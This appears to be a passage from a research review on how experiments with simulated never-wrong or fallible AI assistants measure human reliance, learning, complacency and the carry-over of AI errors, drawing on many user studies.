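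Time on each problem and solo share are equally valid with a never-wrong assistant. Confidence is useful too, if researchers ask for it at the right moments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved visual reasoning puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. A single rating at the end would have mixed up these effects. With a never-wrong assistant, however, researchers cannot detect false confidence in advice, because the advice is always correct.

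Studies in which the assistant is never wrong can still detect whether participants overestimate their own ability. Gaole He and colleagues asked people after each set of six questions how many they had answered correctly, then subtracted the true number. Those who overestimated their performance tended to rely too little on the AI. Researchers using a never-wrong assistant could ask participants how many puzzles they expect to solve without help, then compare these predictions with their scores on an unassisted test.

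Unassisted tests work just as well after a never-wrong assistant as after one that makes mistakes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Some could consult GPT-5 during the first 12, and the researchers had given it the solutions so that its answers would be accurate. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. People who had used the AI did worse on these and were less persistent. Three problems give only a rough score for any one person, but comparing large randomised groups is much more precise.

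Researchers need to define persistence in a way that applies equally to people with and without help. They can't use the time before the first request for help, because the control group can't make one. On the unassisted test, they can record how long people work before giving up, or how many problems they skip.

### When frequent use counts as over-reliance

A person who asks a never-wrong assistant for help on every puzzle still does not over-rely on it in the narrow sense. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of recommendations than the share that are right, which is also impossible when all of them are right. Researchers who want to call this behaviour over-reliance need a third definition, which is using the assistant so much that the person loses something as a result.

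Researchers should state what harm they expect from reliance and measure it. The most obvious harm is lost learning. Raees and Papangelis recommend that studies of reliance measure loss of skill, but few do. Researchers cannot infer this loss from the number of requests, since Wu and colleagues found no association between requests and skill change in the price experiment.

That experiment does allow a rough estimate of how much money being offered cheap hints cost people. In the final phase, those who had been offered them took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the control group. At that pace, they would finish about 4.3 puzzles in eight minutes, compared with 5.2 for the control group. Each solved puzzle in that phase earned 18 cents, so the slower pace cost up to 16 cents. This figure is an average over everyone offered cheap hints, including people who never asked for one, so it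 does not show that any particular participant asked too often. A full account would also subtract whatever participants earned from the hints while they had them.

Whether a participant made a mistake also depends on what she knew. People in the fraction experiment had no warning that they would lose access to the AI, and the instructions encouraged them to use it however they liked. Someone who copied every answer may have learned less, but she had no reason to expect a test. It would be accurate to say that frequent use reduced later performance, but saying that participants "over-relied on the AI" would blame them for an effect they could not foresee.

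## Which conclusions perfect accuracy strengthens and which it weakens

If people learn nothing from an assistant that is always right, it seems safe to conclude that they would also learn nothing from one that is sometimes wrong. It is much less clear that people who learn a lot from an assistant that is always right would also learn from one that makes mistakes. Gajos and Mamykina obtained both kinds of result in their nutrition experiments.

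### Three experiments on nutrition

Gajos and Mamykina studied *incidental learning*, which happens while people are doing something else. For example, a nurse might ask a colleague about one patient and pick up a fact that helps with the next. People learn this way only if they think about what they hear, so the researchers used learning as a sign of how deeply people engage with an AI's advice. They kept every recommendation correct because they were not studying trust.

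Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one of eight facts, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first was a pre-test of what the participant already knew. The second, the intervention, came with whichever kind of help the researchers were testing. The third was a post-test without help. The 24 questions appeared in a mixed order.

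Every participant went through three conditions, with different facts in each. Two were baselines without AI. In the *minimal feedback* baseline, people answered the intervention question and saw only "Correct" or "Not quite". In the *explanation feedback* baseline, they also saw a one-line explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". The third condition offered help from the simulated Meal Assistant, in a form that varied between experiments.

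To measure learning, the researchers compared each person's share of right answers before and after the intervention, using a score called *normalised change*:

c = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the share rises

c = (after − before) / before, if the share falls

The score is zero if the share stays the same. Someone who goes from 50 to 75 per cent scores 0.5, because she has made half the possible improvement. Someone who falls from 50 to 25 per cent scores −0.5.

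A positive average does not prove that people learned. Suppose someone has a 70 per cent chance of answering any question correctly and learns nothing. With two questions before and two after, her expected score is still about 0.08, because of the way the formula treats rises and falls. The scores are therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with the baselines:

| Help from the Meal Assistant | Participants | Learning with the assistant | Learning with minimal feedback | Learning with explanation feedback |
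|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, before answering | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only, before answering | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In the first two experiments, people learned about as much with the assistant as with minimal feedback, and neither difference was statistically significant. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to think harder about advice after committing to an answer. They suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining it with what they knew.

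In the third experiment, the assistant gave the fact but did not say which meal to choose, so participants had to work that out. They learned significantly more than with minimal feedback (p = 0.0007) and about as much as with explanation feedback. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from this kind of help than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255), which fits the idea that the help works by making people think.

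All three kinds of help improved performance while they were available. On the same normalised scale, performance improved from pre-test to intervention by 0.341 to 0.422 with the assistant, compared with 0.110 to 0.178 in the baselines. People could therefore use the recommendations well without learning from them.

The researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants, and every significant difference appeared again. The paper reports 270 participants for this replication in one place and 300 in another, and the counts by gender add up to 300.

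### The best-case argument

Gajos and Mamykina call the assistant's perfect accuracy a key limitation of their work, but they consider it a strength in the first two experiments. The forms of assistance tested there failed to support learning "even in the idealized conditions", so mistakes by the assistant cannot explain the failure. They are less confident in the finding that explanations alone did support learning, and they call for research on how sensitive that result is to the assistant's errors.

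The reasoning about the first two experiments can be extended into a *best-case argument*. An assistant that is always right is the best possible source of information, and errors could only make it harder to learn from. People did not learn from its recommendations and explanations, so they would not learn from the same assistant if it were sometimes wrong.

The explanation feedback baseline strengthens this argument. It used the same explanations as the first experiment's assistant, and people learned significantly more from them (p = 0.018), so the explanations were good enough to teach people something. The baseline differed from the assistant in when people saw the explanations, whether a recommendation came with them, and whether they seemed to come from an AI.

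The argument also has two limits unrelated to errors. First, a non-significant difference does not rule out a small benefit. The other comparisons in the first experiment suggest that the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the assistant and minimal feedback is very roughly −0.07 to 0.11. People may have learned a little from the assistant, though probably less than the 0.136 that explanation feedback added.

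Second, the assistant was the best case only in accuracy. It helped with each fact once, and people might learn more from an occasionally wrong assistant that helped them with the same fact several times.

### Could errors help people learn?

The best-case argument assumes that learning can only fall as accuracy falls. This would be false if errors made people think harder. Suppose the assistant tells a participant that plain rice contains more protein than lentils. She knows this is wrong, so she starts reading each explanation carefully before accepting the advice. She might then learn more from the remaining correct explanations than she would have from a perfect assistant she never questioned.

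A simple model shows how much harder she would have to think. Let e be the share of explanations that she thinks through, and p the share that are right. Suppose that thinking through a right explanation teaches her one unit and thinking through a wrong one costs her one unit. Her average learning per question is then

e × [p − (1 − p)] = e × (2p − 1)

If a user thinks through 10 per cent of a perfect assistant's explanations, she learns 0.10 units per question. An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time would teach her more if she thought through more than 12.5 per cent of its explanations. At 80 per cent accuracy, the threshold is about 17 per cent.

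These increases are small because she pays so little attention to the perfect assistant. If she thought through 60 per cent of its explanations, she would have to think through 75 per cent to do as well with an assistant that was 90 per cent accurate, and all of them with one that was 80 per cent accurate. The small increases are a problem for the best-case argument, because Gajos and Mamykina attribute their negative results to people not engaging deeply with the advice. If that is right, a fairly small rise in engagement could make up for some errors.

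The idea that errors can increase effort has some support. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people who use AI learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, and that they are more likely to check if they have come across the assistant's errors or been told how often it makes them. The theory draws on earlier findings that people monitor a machine less once it has proved reliable, and that easy, accurate practice can teach less than harder practice. These findings make it plausible that an assistant that makes errors could sometimes teach people more than one that is never wrong, but they do not show that it does.

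Evidence from the workplace supports the same conclusion. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, and a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. According to a summary in Big Think, recruiters with better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve, while those with worse AI were more alert and improved their own skills.

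Other evidence suggests that errors mostly mislead learners. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning science and technology online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Most struggled to detect the errors, even with reading materials and internet access, and undetected errors harmed their learning. Stevens News reports that people who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those who did not. The study was quasi-experimental, so it is weaker evidence of causation than a fully randomised experiment, but the gap is very large.

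These findings are compatible if errors make people think harder only when people notice them. Professional recruiters can often tell when a recommendation is poor because they already know how to judge a résumé, but someone learning a subject from a chatbot usually can't spot its errors. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which learners missed errors because they trusted the chatbot too much, had too much to take in, or cared more about short-term gains.

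The best-case argument is therefore fairly safe for the nutrition experiments, where many participants would not have noticed a mistake. It would be less safe for the Irvine puzzles, where participants would have recognized a wrong hint from the solutions and might well have thought more carefully about later hints.

### Later studies with assistants that make mistakes

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest later experiment with a fallible assistant. The analysis included 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without a simulated assistant, then five more alone. The assistant was right 71.4 per cent of the time.

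People who had seen recommendations with ordinary explanations got 39 per cent of the final questions right, after adjustment for their first test, compared with 32 per cent for people who had no AI. This difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. This result fits the best-case argument, although the confidence interval for the size of the effect also includes a modest benefit.

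Some participants instead saw a *contrastive explanation*, which compared the AI's choice with one that many people would make and explained why the AI's was better. They got 47 per cent of the final questions right, significantly more than either of the other two groups. People can therefore learn from a fallible assistant even when it tells them what to choose.

The nutrition explanations were contrastive too, since a reason for choosing one of two meals is also a reason against the other. People did not learn detectably from them when a perfect assistant also gave a recommendation, yet in the exercise task they learned from contrastive explanations that came with a fallible assistant's recommendations. This difference can't be attributed to the assistant's errors, because the exercise task also had more options and more assisted questions, its explanations named the tempting alternative,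 and no group had a perfect assistant for comparison. Still, the exercise result shows that the negative finding should be limited to two particular ways of giving advice about meals, not extended to all recommendations that come with explanations.

The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is also more reliable than the comparisons with the group that had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20 per cent but describe no such rule for the group without AI. This difference may make the AI groups look better than they were.

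*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports an image-classification experiment with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI, but did not notably improve what they could do later. This agrees with the first two nutrition experiments, and the AI's errors do not seem to have made people learn more.

### Explanation-only help when explanations are wrong

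The success of explanation-only help calls for more caution because it depends on people using the information they receive. If the assistant wrongly says that avocados are low in fat, a participant will use that claim to choose the wrong meal, and there will be no recommendation to make her suspicious. The effort of reasoning may also help her remember the false claim, as it would have helped her remember a true one.

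In the third experiment, explanation-only help produced 0.204 more learning than minimal feedback (0.342 − 0.138). If a wrong explanation did as much harm as a right one does good, and people thought equally hard about both, the benefit would shrink to 0.12 at 80 per cent accuracy. If it did three times as much harm, the benefit would disappear at 75 per cent. The experiment included no wrong explanations, so it can't show which assumption about harm is closer to the truth.

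Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested explanation-only help with controlled errors. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each one A or B. The answer depended on whether one part of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that part. The highlighting was in exactly the right place for some participants and shifted for others, so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the right part. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

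| Overlap between the highlighting and the part that mattered | Correct predictions in the final 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so most of the benefit had gone by the time the overlap fell to 70 per cent. At 70 per cent overlap and below, nobody got more than 75 per cent right. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower with the 85 per cent heatmaps, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7.

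This is good evidence that explanation-only help can be sensitive to errors, but we can't tell from it how much the nutrition result would shrink. Baer and colleagues made every heatmap in the less correct conditions slightly wrong, whereas a fallible Meal Assistant might give several true facts and then a false one. Their participants also kept the heatmaps during the final test and were learning to predict an invented AI rather than learning about a real subject.

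In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) kept the AI's advice always correct but varied whether its explanations were correct. They asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. One group had no AI, and the others saw correct answers alone, with correct explanations, or with incorrect explanations. Afterwards, everyone classified six buildings without help.

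People who had seen right explanations identified 72.5 per cent of these buildings, compared with 63.3 per cent for those who had seen wrong ones. This difference was not significant (p = 0.085), although the paper's abstract describes wrong explanations as harming people's ability to do the task. Most of the difference also existed before the AI appeared, since the group with right explanations improved by only 2.5 percentage points more than the other group from the first test to the last (13.7 points compared with 11.2). The evidence that wrong explanations hurt people's understanding is somewhat better, because people who had seen them described the styles less well than people who had seen answers alone.

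People who saw only the correct answers also improved, by 13.8 points, while those without AI got slightly worse. In some tasks, then, an assistant that is never wrong can teach people through its recommendations alone. A photograph labeled with its correct style is a useful example of that style, which may be why people learned more from it than from a recommended meal. But participants always had the right answer, so the experiment does not show what happens when people have only a wrong explanation to rely on.

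### Comparing ways of giving help

People in the nutrition experiments appeared to learn more from an explanation alone than from a recommendation with an explanation, but Gajos and Mamykina tested these designs in separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people between them. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers (217 of 251), while most in the third were paid workers (185 of 221).

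The shared baselines make the comparison more convincing. Explanation-only help produced 0.204 more learning than minimal feedback. The recommendation with an explanation produced only 0.017 more, and 0.036 less when people answered first. The replication of the third experiment used only volunteers and reached the same conclusions, so the mix of participants is unlikely to explain the difference. The displays also differed slightly, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the first two. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because people learned from explanation feedback even though nothing drew attention to it.

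Even a properly randomised comparison would only show how the designs rank when the help is correct. When some explanations are wrong, a design that makes people think about them may do more harm than one people barely think about, because they may learn more false facts from it. The advantage of explanation-only help could therefore shrink or reverse as errors become more common. It could also grow, if people who work through explanations are better at spotting bad ones.

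### When perfect help weakens skill

A never-wrong assistant can also leave people worse at a task, as suggested by a study in which Irvine participants who had been offered cheap hints worked more slowly. If such a result holds up, the harm can occur without errors, so developers could not remove it just by making the assistant more accurate.

The total harm an assistant does to skill depends on how often people use it as well as on how much harm each use does. So even if perfect help weakens skill, imperfect help may not weaken it more. Suppose a participant loses one unit of practice with each correct hint and two with each wrong one. At 80 per cent accuracy, the average loss is 1.2 units per hint. The less accurate assistant would still do less harm overall than a perfect one if its errors made people ask for at least 17 per cent fewer hints.

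A drop of that size is plausible. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) cites earlier research in which low reliability reduced both trust and reliance. But in the paper's own experiment, people who were told which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong relied on it more in other cases. Cabrera et al. suggest that the AI seemed more reliable once its errors were predictable. Errors may therefore reduce use most when people cannot tell where to expect them.

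Errors could also change what people learn from the hints they still ask for, since a wrong hint might prompt them to check more or teach them a false pattern. An experiment with only correct hints cannot show which effect is larger.

### What each kind of result supports

| Result with a never-wrong assistant | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | Errors did not prevent the benefit. The same assistant would probably not help if it made mistakes that people failed to notice. | Whether noticeable errors would make people think harder, and whether the study missed a small benefit |
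| Benefit | Correct help of this kind can work. | How much of the benefit remains when some of the help is wrong |
| Harm | Help can do harm without being wrong, and greater accuracy alone would not prevent it. | Whether an assistant that makes mistakes would do more harm or less |
| Difference between designs | One design works better than another when the help is correct. | Whether the same design is better when some of the help is wrong |

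## What happens when the assistant is wrong

When a study's simulated assistant is never wrong, researchers can't observe whether participants detect its errors, adopt its wrong answers, or regain trust after a mistake. Participants can check what the assistant tells them, but checking never reveals a mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the assistant was right four times in a row for some participants and then argued for a wrong answer.

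### A mistake after a flawless run

The analysis of the third of their four experiments included 420 students. The students first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then got advice on five of the questions from an assistant, the language model GPT-4.5. On the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the assistant always argued against that answer.

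Jones and colleagues also randomly varied the feedback and the form of the advice. About half the participants saw the correct answer after each question. About half discussed each question with the assistant for up to five minutes, while the others saw a single line naming an answer. The table shows how many people gave up their right answer to the fifth question:

| Advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
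|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people were much more likely to accept the assistant's error if it had been right until then, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. The figures for conversations may be slightly too low, because the model sometimes abandoned a false position that the researchers had told it to defend.

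The gap between 67 and 21 per cent does not show how much the flawless run raised acceptance, because the four wrong answers probably lowered it. In the fourth experiment, which offers a better baseline, 83 per cent of people gave way when the assistant contradicted them on the first question. After four right answers, 90 per cent did, a difference that chance could explain. However, the advice on the first question was true more often than the advice on the last. Correcting for this gave a rise from 74 to 90 per cent (p = 0.04), although another correction gave weaker evidence (p = 0.10). Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these assistants starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

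A flawless run may have a larger effect when people are sure of their own answer. In the third experiment, among people whose assistant had been flawless until then, 67 per cent of those who had seen feedback accepted its error, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. The 95 per cent interval for this difference is very roughly 10 to 48 percentage points. But the feedback also showed people that they had been confidently wrong on two of the first four questions. When an assistant is never wrong, the person is wrong in every disagreement, so people may learn to doubt themselves as well as to trust the assistant.

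The Irvine participants also had a flawless assistant and saw the solution after every puzzle. Their hints were more like the one-line messages, which only 25 per cent of people accepted after a flawless run. But that figure comes from questions people felt sure about, and people usually ask for a hint when they are stuck. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants felt unsure about the last question. After a flawless run of conversations, 96 per cent of the 24 people who then received wrong advice accepted it.

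People can also resist an error without becoming more cautious about the assistant. On the first four questions of the conversations without feedback, participants accepted 81 per cent of the right arguments that contradicted their answers and only 48 per cent of the wrong ones. Yet those who had heard only wrong arguments were no harder to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

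### Complacency and the first failure

Automation researchers call it *complacency* when people check a machine less than they should because it has worked well so far, as participants did in 1993 experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. In the related *first-failure effect*, people respond especially badly to a previously reliable machine's first mistake because they have stopped expecting one.

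In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, assistants that had been right on the first four questions failed on the fifth. The experiment ended there, so it can't show whether people would have handled a second failure better.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, while a label on the screen gave an answer. In one experiment, the labels were all correct at first and participants received feedback. When some labels were later wrong, participants made more mistakes on those pairs than on correctly labelled ones. They also made more mistakes on those pairs than people in an earlier experiment who had been told to ignore the labels, though this comparison is weaker evidence because it is between separate experiments. Fysh and Bindemann conclude that feedback increased reliance on the labels.

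Simply believing that a system is accurate can have a similar effect. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 students received predictions from a face-matching program that was about 93 per cent accurate throughout. They were told that its accuracy was 95 per cent for some pairs of faces, 70 per cent for others, and unknown for the rest. When the program was wrong, students' odds of answering correctly were about 44 per cent higher if they had been told its accuracy was 70 per cent than if they had been told it was 95 per cent. When it was right, their odds were about 17 per cent lower with the 70 per cent figure. Each student saw only 10 or 11 wrong predictions, so the size of the first effect is uncertain.

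Checking less is a mistake only if there are errors to find. Let p be the assistant's accuracy, k the chance that a check catches a wrong answer, and V the value of avoiding the mistake. Then the expected gain from a check is

(1 − p) × k × V

Suppose a wrong hint makes an Irvine participant lose a puzzle worth 15 cents, and checking catches 80 per cent of wrong hints. A check is then worth 2.4 cents if the assistant is 80 per cent accurate, 0.6 cents if it is 95 per cent accurate and nothing if it is 100 per cent accurate. Someone who earns 15 cents every 100 seconds should therefore spend up to 16 seconds checking a hint from the first assistant, up to four seconds checking one from the second and no time checking one from the third.

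Researchers can still record whether people check a never-wrong assistant, for example by measuring how long they spend on the clues after a hint. But if people check less, researchers can't call it complacency, because people lose nothing by it. In the Irvine experiments, time spent checking hints would even lower a participant's reward rate.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave studied it using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

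In their first study, 121 people worked without AI and 238 could open a chat with the language model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give a randomly chosen answer to each question, either the right one or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without AI got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chat got 71.0 per cent right when its advice was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

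When participants opened the chat, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. These figures exclude the nearly half of questions on which participants never opened the chat. Across all questions where the model would have given wrong advice, participants followed it about 42 per cent of the time.

Many people would also have made those mistakes without the advice, since those without AI got more than half the questions wrong. Access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the chat affected only people who opened it, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. That effect is large, but much smaller than readers might assume from the 79.8 per cent figure.

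Access to the AI also raised people's confidence by more than their accuracy. Confidence averaged 77.0 per cent among people with access and 65.3 per cent among those without it. About half the advice was right, and accuracy rose by about five points on average. If all the advice had been right, accuracy would have risen by about 25 points, more than confidence did.

Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, shows how a never-wrong design could lead researchers to misread a useful intervention. Some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been correct:

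| When people opened the chat | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback made people much better at telling right advice from wrong, raising d′, the discernment measure described earlier, from roughly 0.3 to 1.2. With a never-wrong assistant, the researchers would have seen only the first row and might have concluded that payment and feedback made people a little more compliant. The researchers varied the two together, so the study can't show which mattered more. Even when payment gave them a reason to be careful and feedback could show them the AI's mistakes, people still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

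### An assistant that is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. Across five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

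The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The more capable models they tried often answered most of them correctly, so the experiments don't show how often a typical assistant makes mistakes.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask AI for advice declined only 3 per cent. Across the conditions with no money at stake, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent, so people must have given up right answers they would otherwise have reached, as well as guessing less often by themselves. With no money at stake, access to AI also raised people's confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

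Marcoccia and colleagues made the assistant's advice almost always wrong so that its quality could not justify people's reliance on it. They point out that following good advice is sensible, so when an assistant is usually right, it is hard to tell a loss of independent judgement from an efficient division of labour. Wu and colleagues instead made every hint correct, to rule out bad hints as an explanation for their results.

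However, participants may not realise that an unreliable assistant is unreliable. In some conditions, they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Someone who thought the AI was right 70 per cent of the time would expect to gain four cents by following it (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), so following it would be reasonable given her belief, even though that belief was false. Marcoccia and colleagues show that relying on the assistant did harm, but some participants may have been misinformed about it rather than careless.

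Money did make people more careful. In an experiment where they were reminded of the payments before every question, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 out of six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They declined to answer 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 2 per cent with no money at stake, but people without AI who faced the same payments declined 41 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this effect to a finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids.

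Studies with an almost-always-wrong assistant have the opposite limitation to studies with a never-wrong one. Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong advice, but they have too little right advice for comparison, so they can't tell whether people judge advice badly or follow almost any advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Researchers could test this with a never-wrong assistant, but they could not show that people were wrong to stop.

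Without feedback, participants may not be able to tell an assistant that is never wrong from one that makes mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, people felt unsure about the last question. They adopted the assistant's answer to it 90 per cent of the time if the assistant had been right on the first four questions, and 89 per cent of the time if it had been wrong on all four. In situations like this, a study with a never-wrong assistant may show fairly well how much people rely on AI, but not how much that reliance harms them.

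### After the errors stop

An assistant can also become less accurate for a while and then improve. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave 131 people advice from a simulated AI as they sorted images. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes into two types. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 per cent over the next 72, and returned to 90 per cent for the last 72.

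People's performance fell when the advice got worse and recovered fully when it improved. Their reported trust changed little when accuracy first dropped to 75 per cent. It fell clearly only after the later drops, and had not recovered by the end.

This is useful evidence that trust and reliance can recover at different rates, but the study had no comparison group that received steady advice throughout, so trust might have fallen even without the errors, perhaps because people got tired of the task. The researchers also measured trust with a single question, and 72 images may have been too few for trust to recover. In Kahr and colleagues' experiment with legal cases, trust recovered quickly after errors.

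A researcher using an assistant that is never wrong could ask people how much they trust it and count how often they follow its advice. If reported trust and the rate of following advice both stayed high, they might appear to measure the same thing, because nothing in the experiment would have made them differ.

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning can protect people from an AI's errors, by telling some participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Those participants were not clearly better at resisting wrong advice, and they benefited slightly less from right advice. Gajos and Mamykina's warning about the Meal Assistant may therefore have done little to make people behave as they would with an assistant that really made mistakes.

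### Errors that outlast the assistant

People can keep making an assistant's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images of fictitious tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. For some participants, a simulated AI labelled the samples. It labelled 50 of 60 correctly, but was always wrong on samples in which 40 per cent of the cells were one colour and 60 per cent the other.

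The task was easy without help. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those working alone misclassified only 6 per cent of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 35 per cent for those who saw its labels. Everyone then classified more samples without the AI. People who had used it still misclassified 18 per cent of the kind it had got wrong, compared with 5 per cent for those who had worked alone. The people who had used the AI also tended to apply its mistaken rule to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, although it had never labelled any such samples.

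Noticing the errors did not reliably prevent this. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of people who had used the AI said they had detected mistakes in its advice, and in the third, about 81 per cent of participants said so. Practising alone first did not help either. In the third experiment, people who had worked through 40 samples before the AI began to label them then misclassified 37 per cent of the affected kind of sample, the same share as people who had its help from the start.

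The researchers kept the wrong labels out of the opening trials so that people would not lose trust in the AI too early. In the second and third experiments, people repeated more of the AI's mistakes later in the assisted phase than earlier. Vicente and Matute think this could reflect growing trust in the AI, habit or tiredness. A study that ended during those opening trials would have included none of the AI's mistakes.

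If people do worse on an unassisted test after getting help from an assistant that made no errors, they can't have learned errors from it, so less practice is a more likely explanation. But the test can't measure how much worse they would have done if the assistant had also taught them something false.

Carry-over could also make flawless help look better than it is. If hints make the marks in the Irvine puzzles easier to learn, people might do better on the final puzzles without reasoning any better about the clues. Researchers could check this by including some final puzzles in which the marks no longer match the positions.

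Adding a few random errors might not reveal the problem that Vicente and Matute found. Their AI was always wrong about the same kind of sample, so people could learn a consistent false rule. If its ten mistakes had been scattered among different kinds, there would have been no such rule to learn. To study inherited errors, researchers therefore need to make the assistant wrong in a consistent way and include the affected items in the unassisted test.

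Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the carry-over. People may have learned the AI's rule, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on its labels. The third experiment fits the first explanation better, because people's errors did not fall significantly when the AI's help ended.

The second explanation could also apply to flawless help. People used to receiving correct hints may need a few puzzles to get back into the habit of working alone, so a short test right after the help ends could make a temporary adjustment look like a loss of skill. Researchers can check for this by comparing the gap between the groups on the first and last puzzles of the unassisted test. If the gap closes, people were probably readjusting.

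## Testing whether a finding holds for real assistants

Wu and colleagues end their paper on the use of hints by suggesting that people who build AI systems encourage users to try a problem first, delay help, give partial hints or prompt reflection. Their evidence comes from hints that were always right, appeared after one click and lowered participants' scores. A designer who wants to apply this advice to a chatbot needs to know whether the effects hold when help carries no penalty, can be wrong and comes only after users have put a question into words.

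### Doubts about simulated systems and long sessions

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, seven of which used simulated systems, and warn that such systems may not reproduce how people behave with real AI. They base the warning on earlier papers and do not compare results from simulated and real systems, so they do not show how large the risk is. Most of the seven simulated systems probably made mistakes, because the review included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which normally requires some wrong advice.

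Using a live model would also address only one of their concerns. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, and about 45 per cent used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Most tasks had a fixed right answer, and participants could only accept or reject the AI's advice. Even with a real AI, crowd workers doing an unfamiliar task once may not behave like professionals who do such work every day.

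Long sessions may also affect reliance. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with predictions from a real classifier. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction, and randomised the order. This let them measure over-reliance at ten points in the session.

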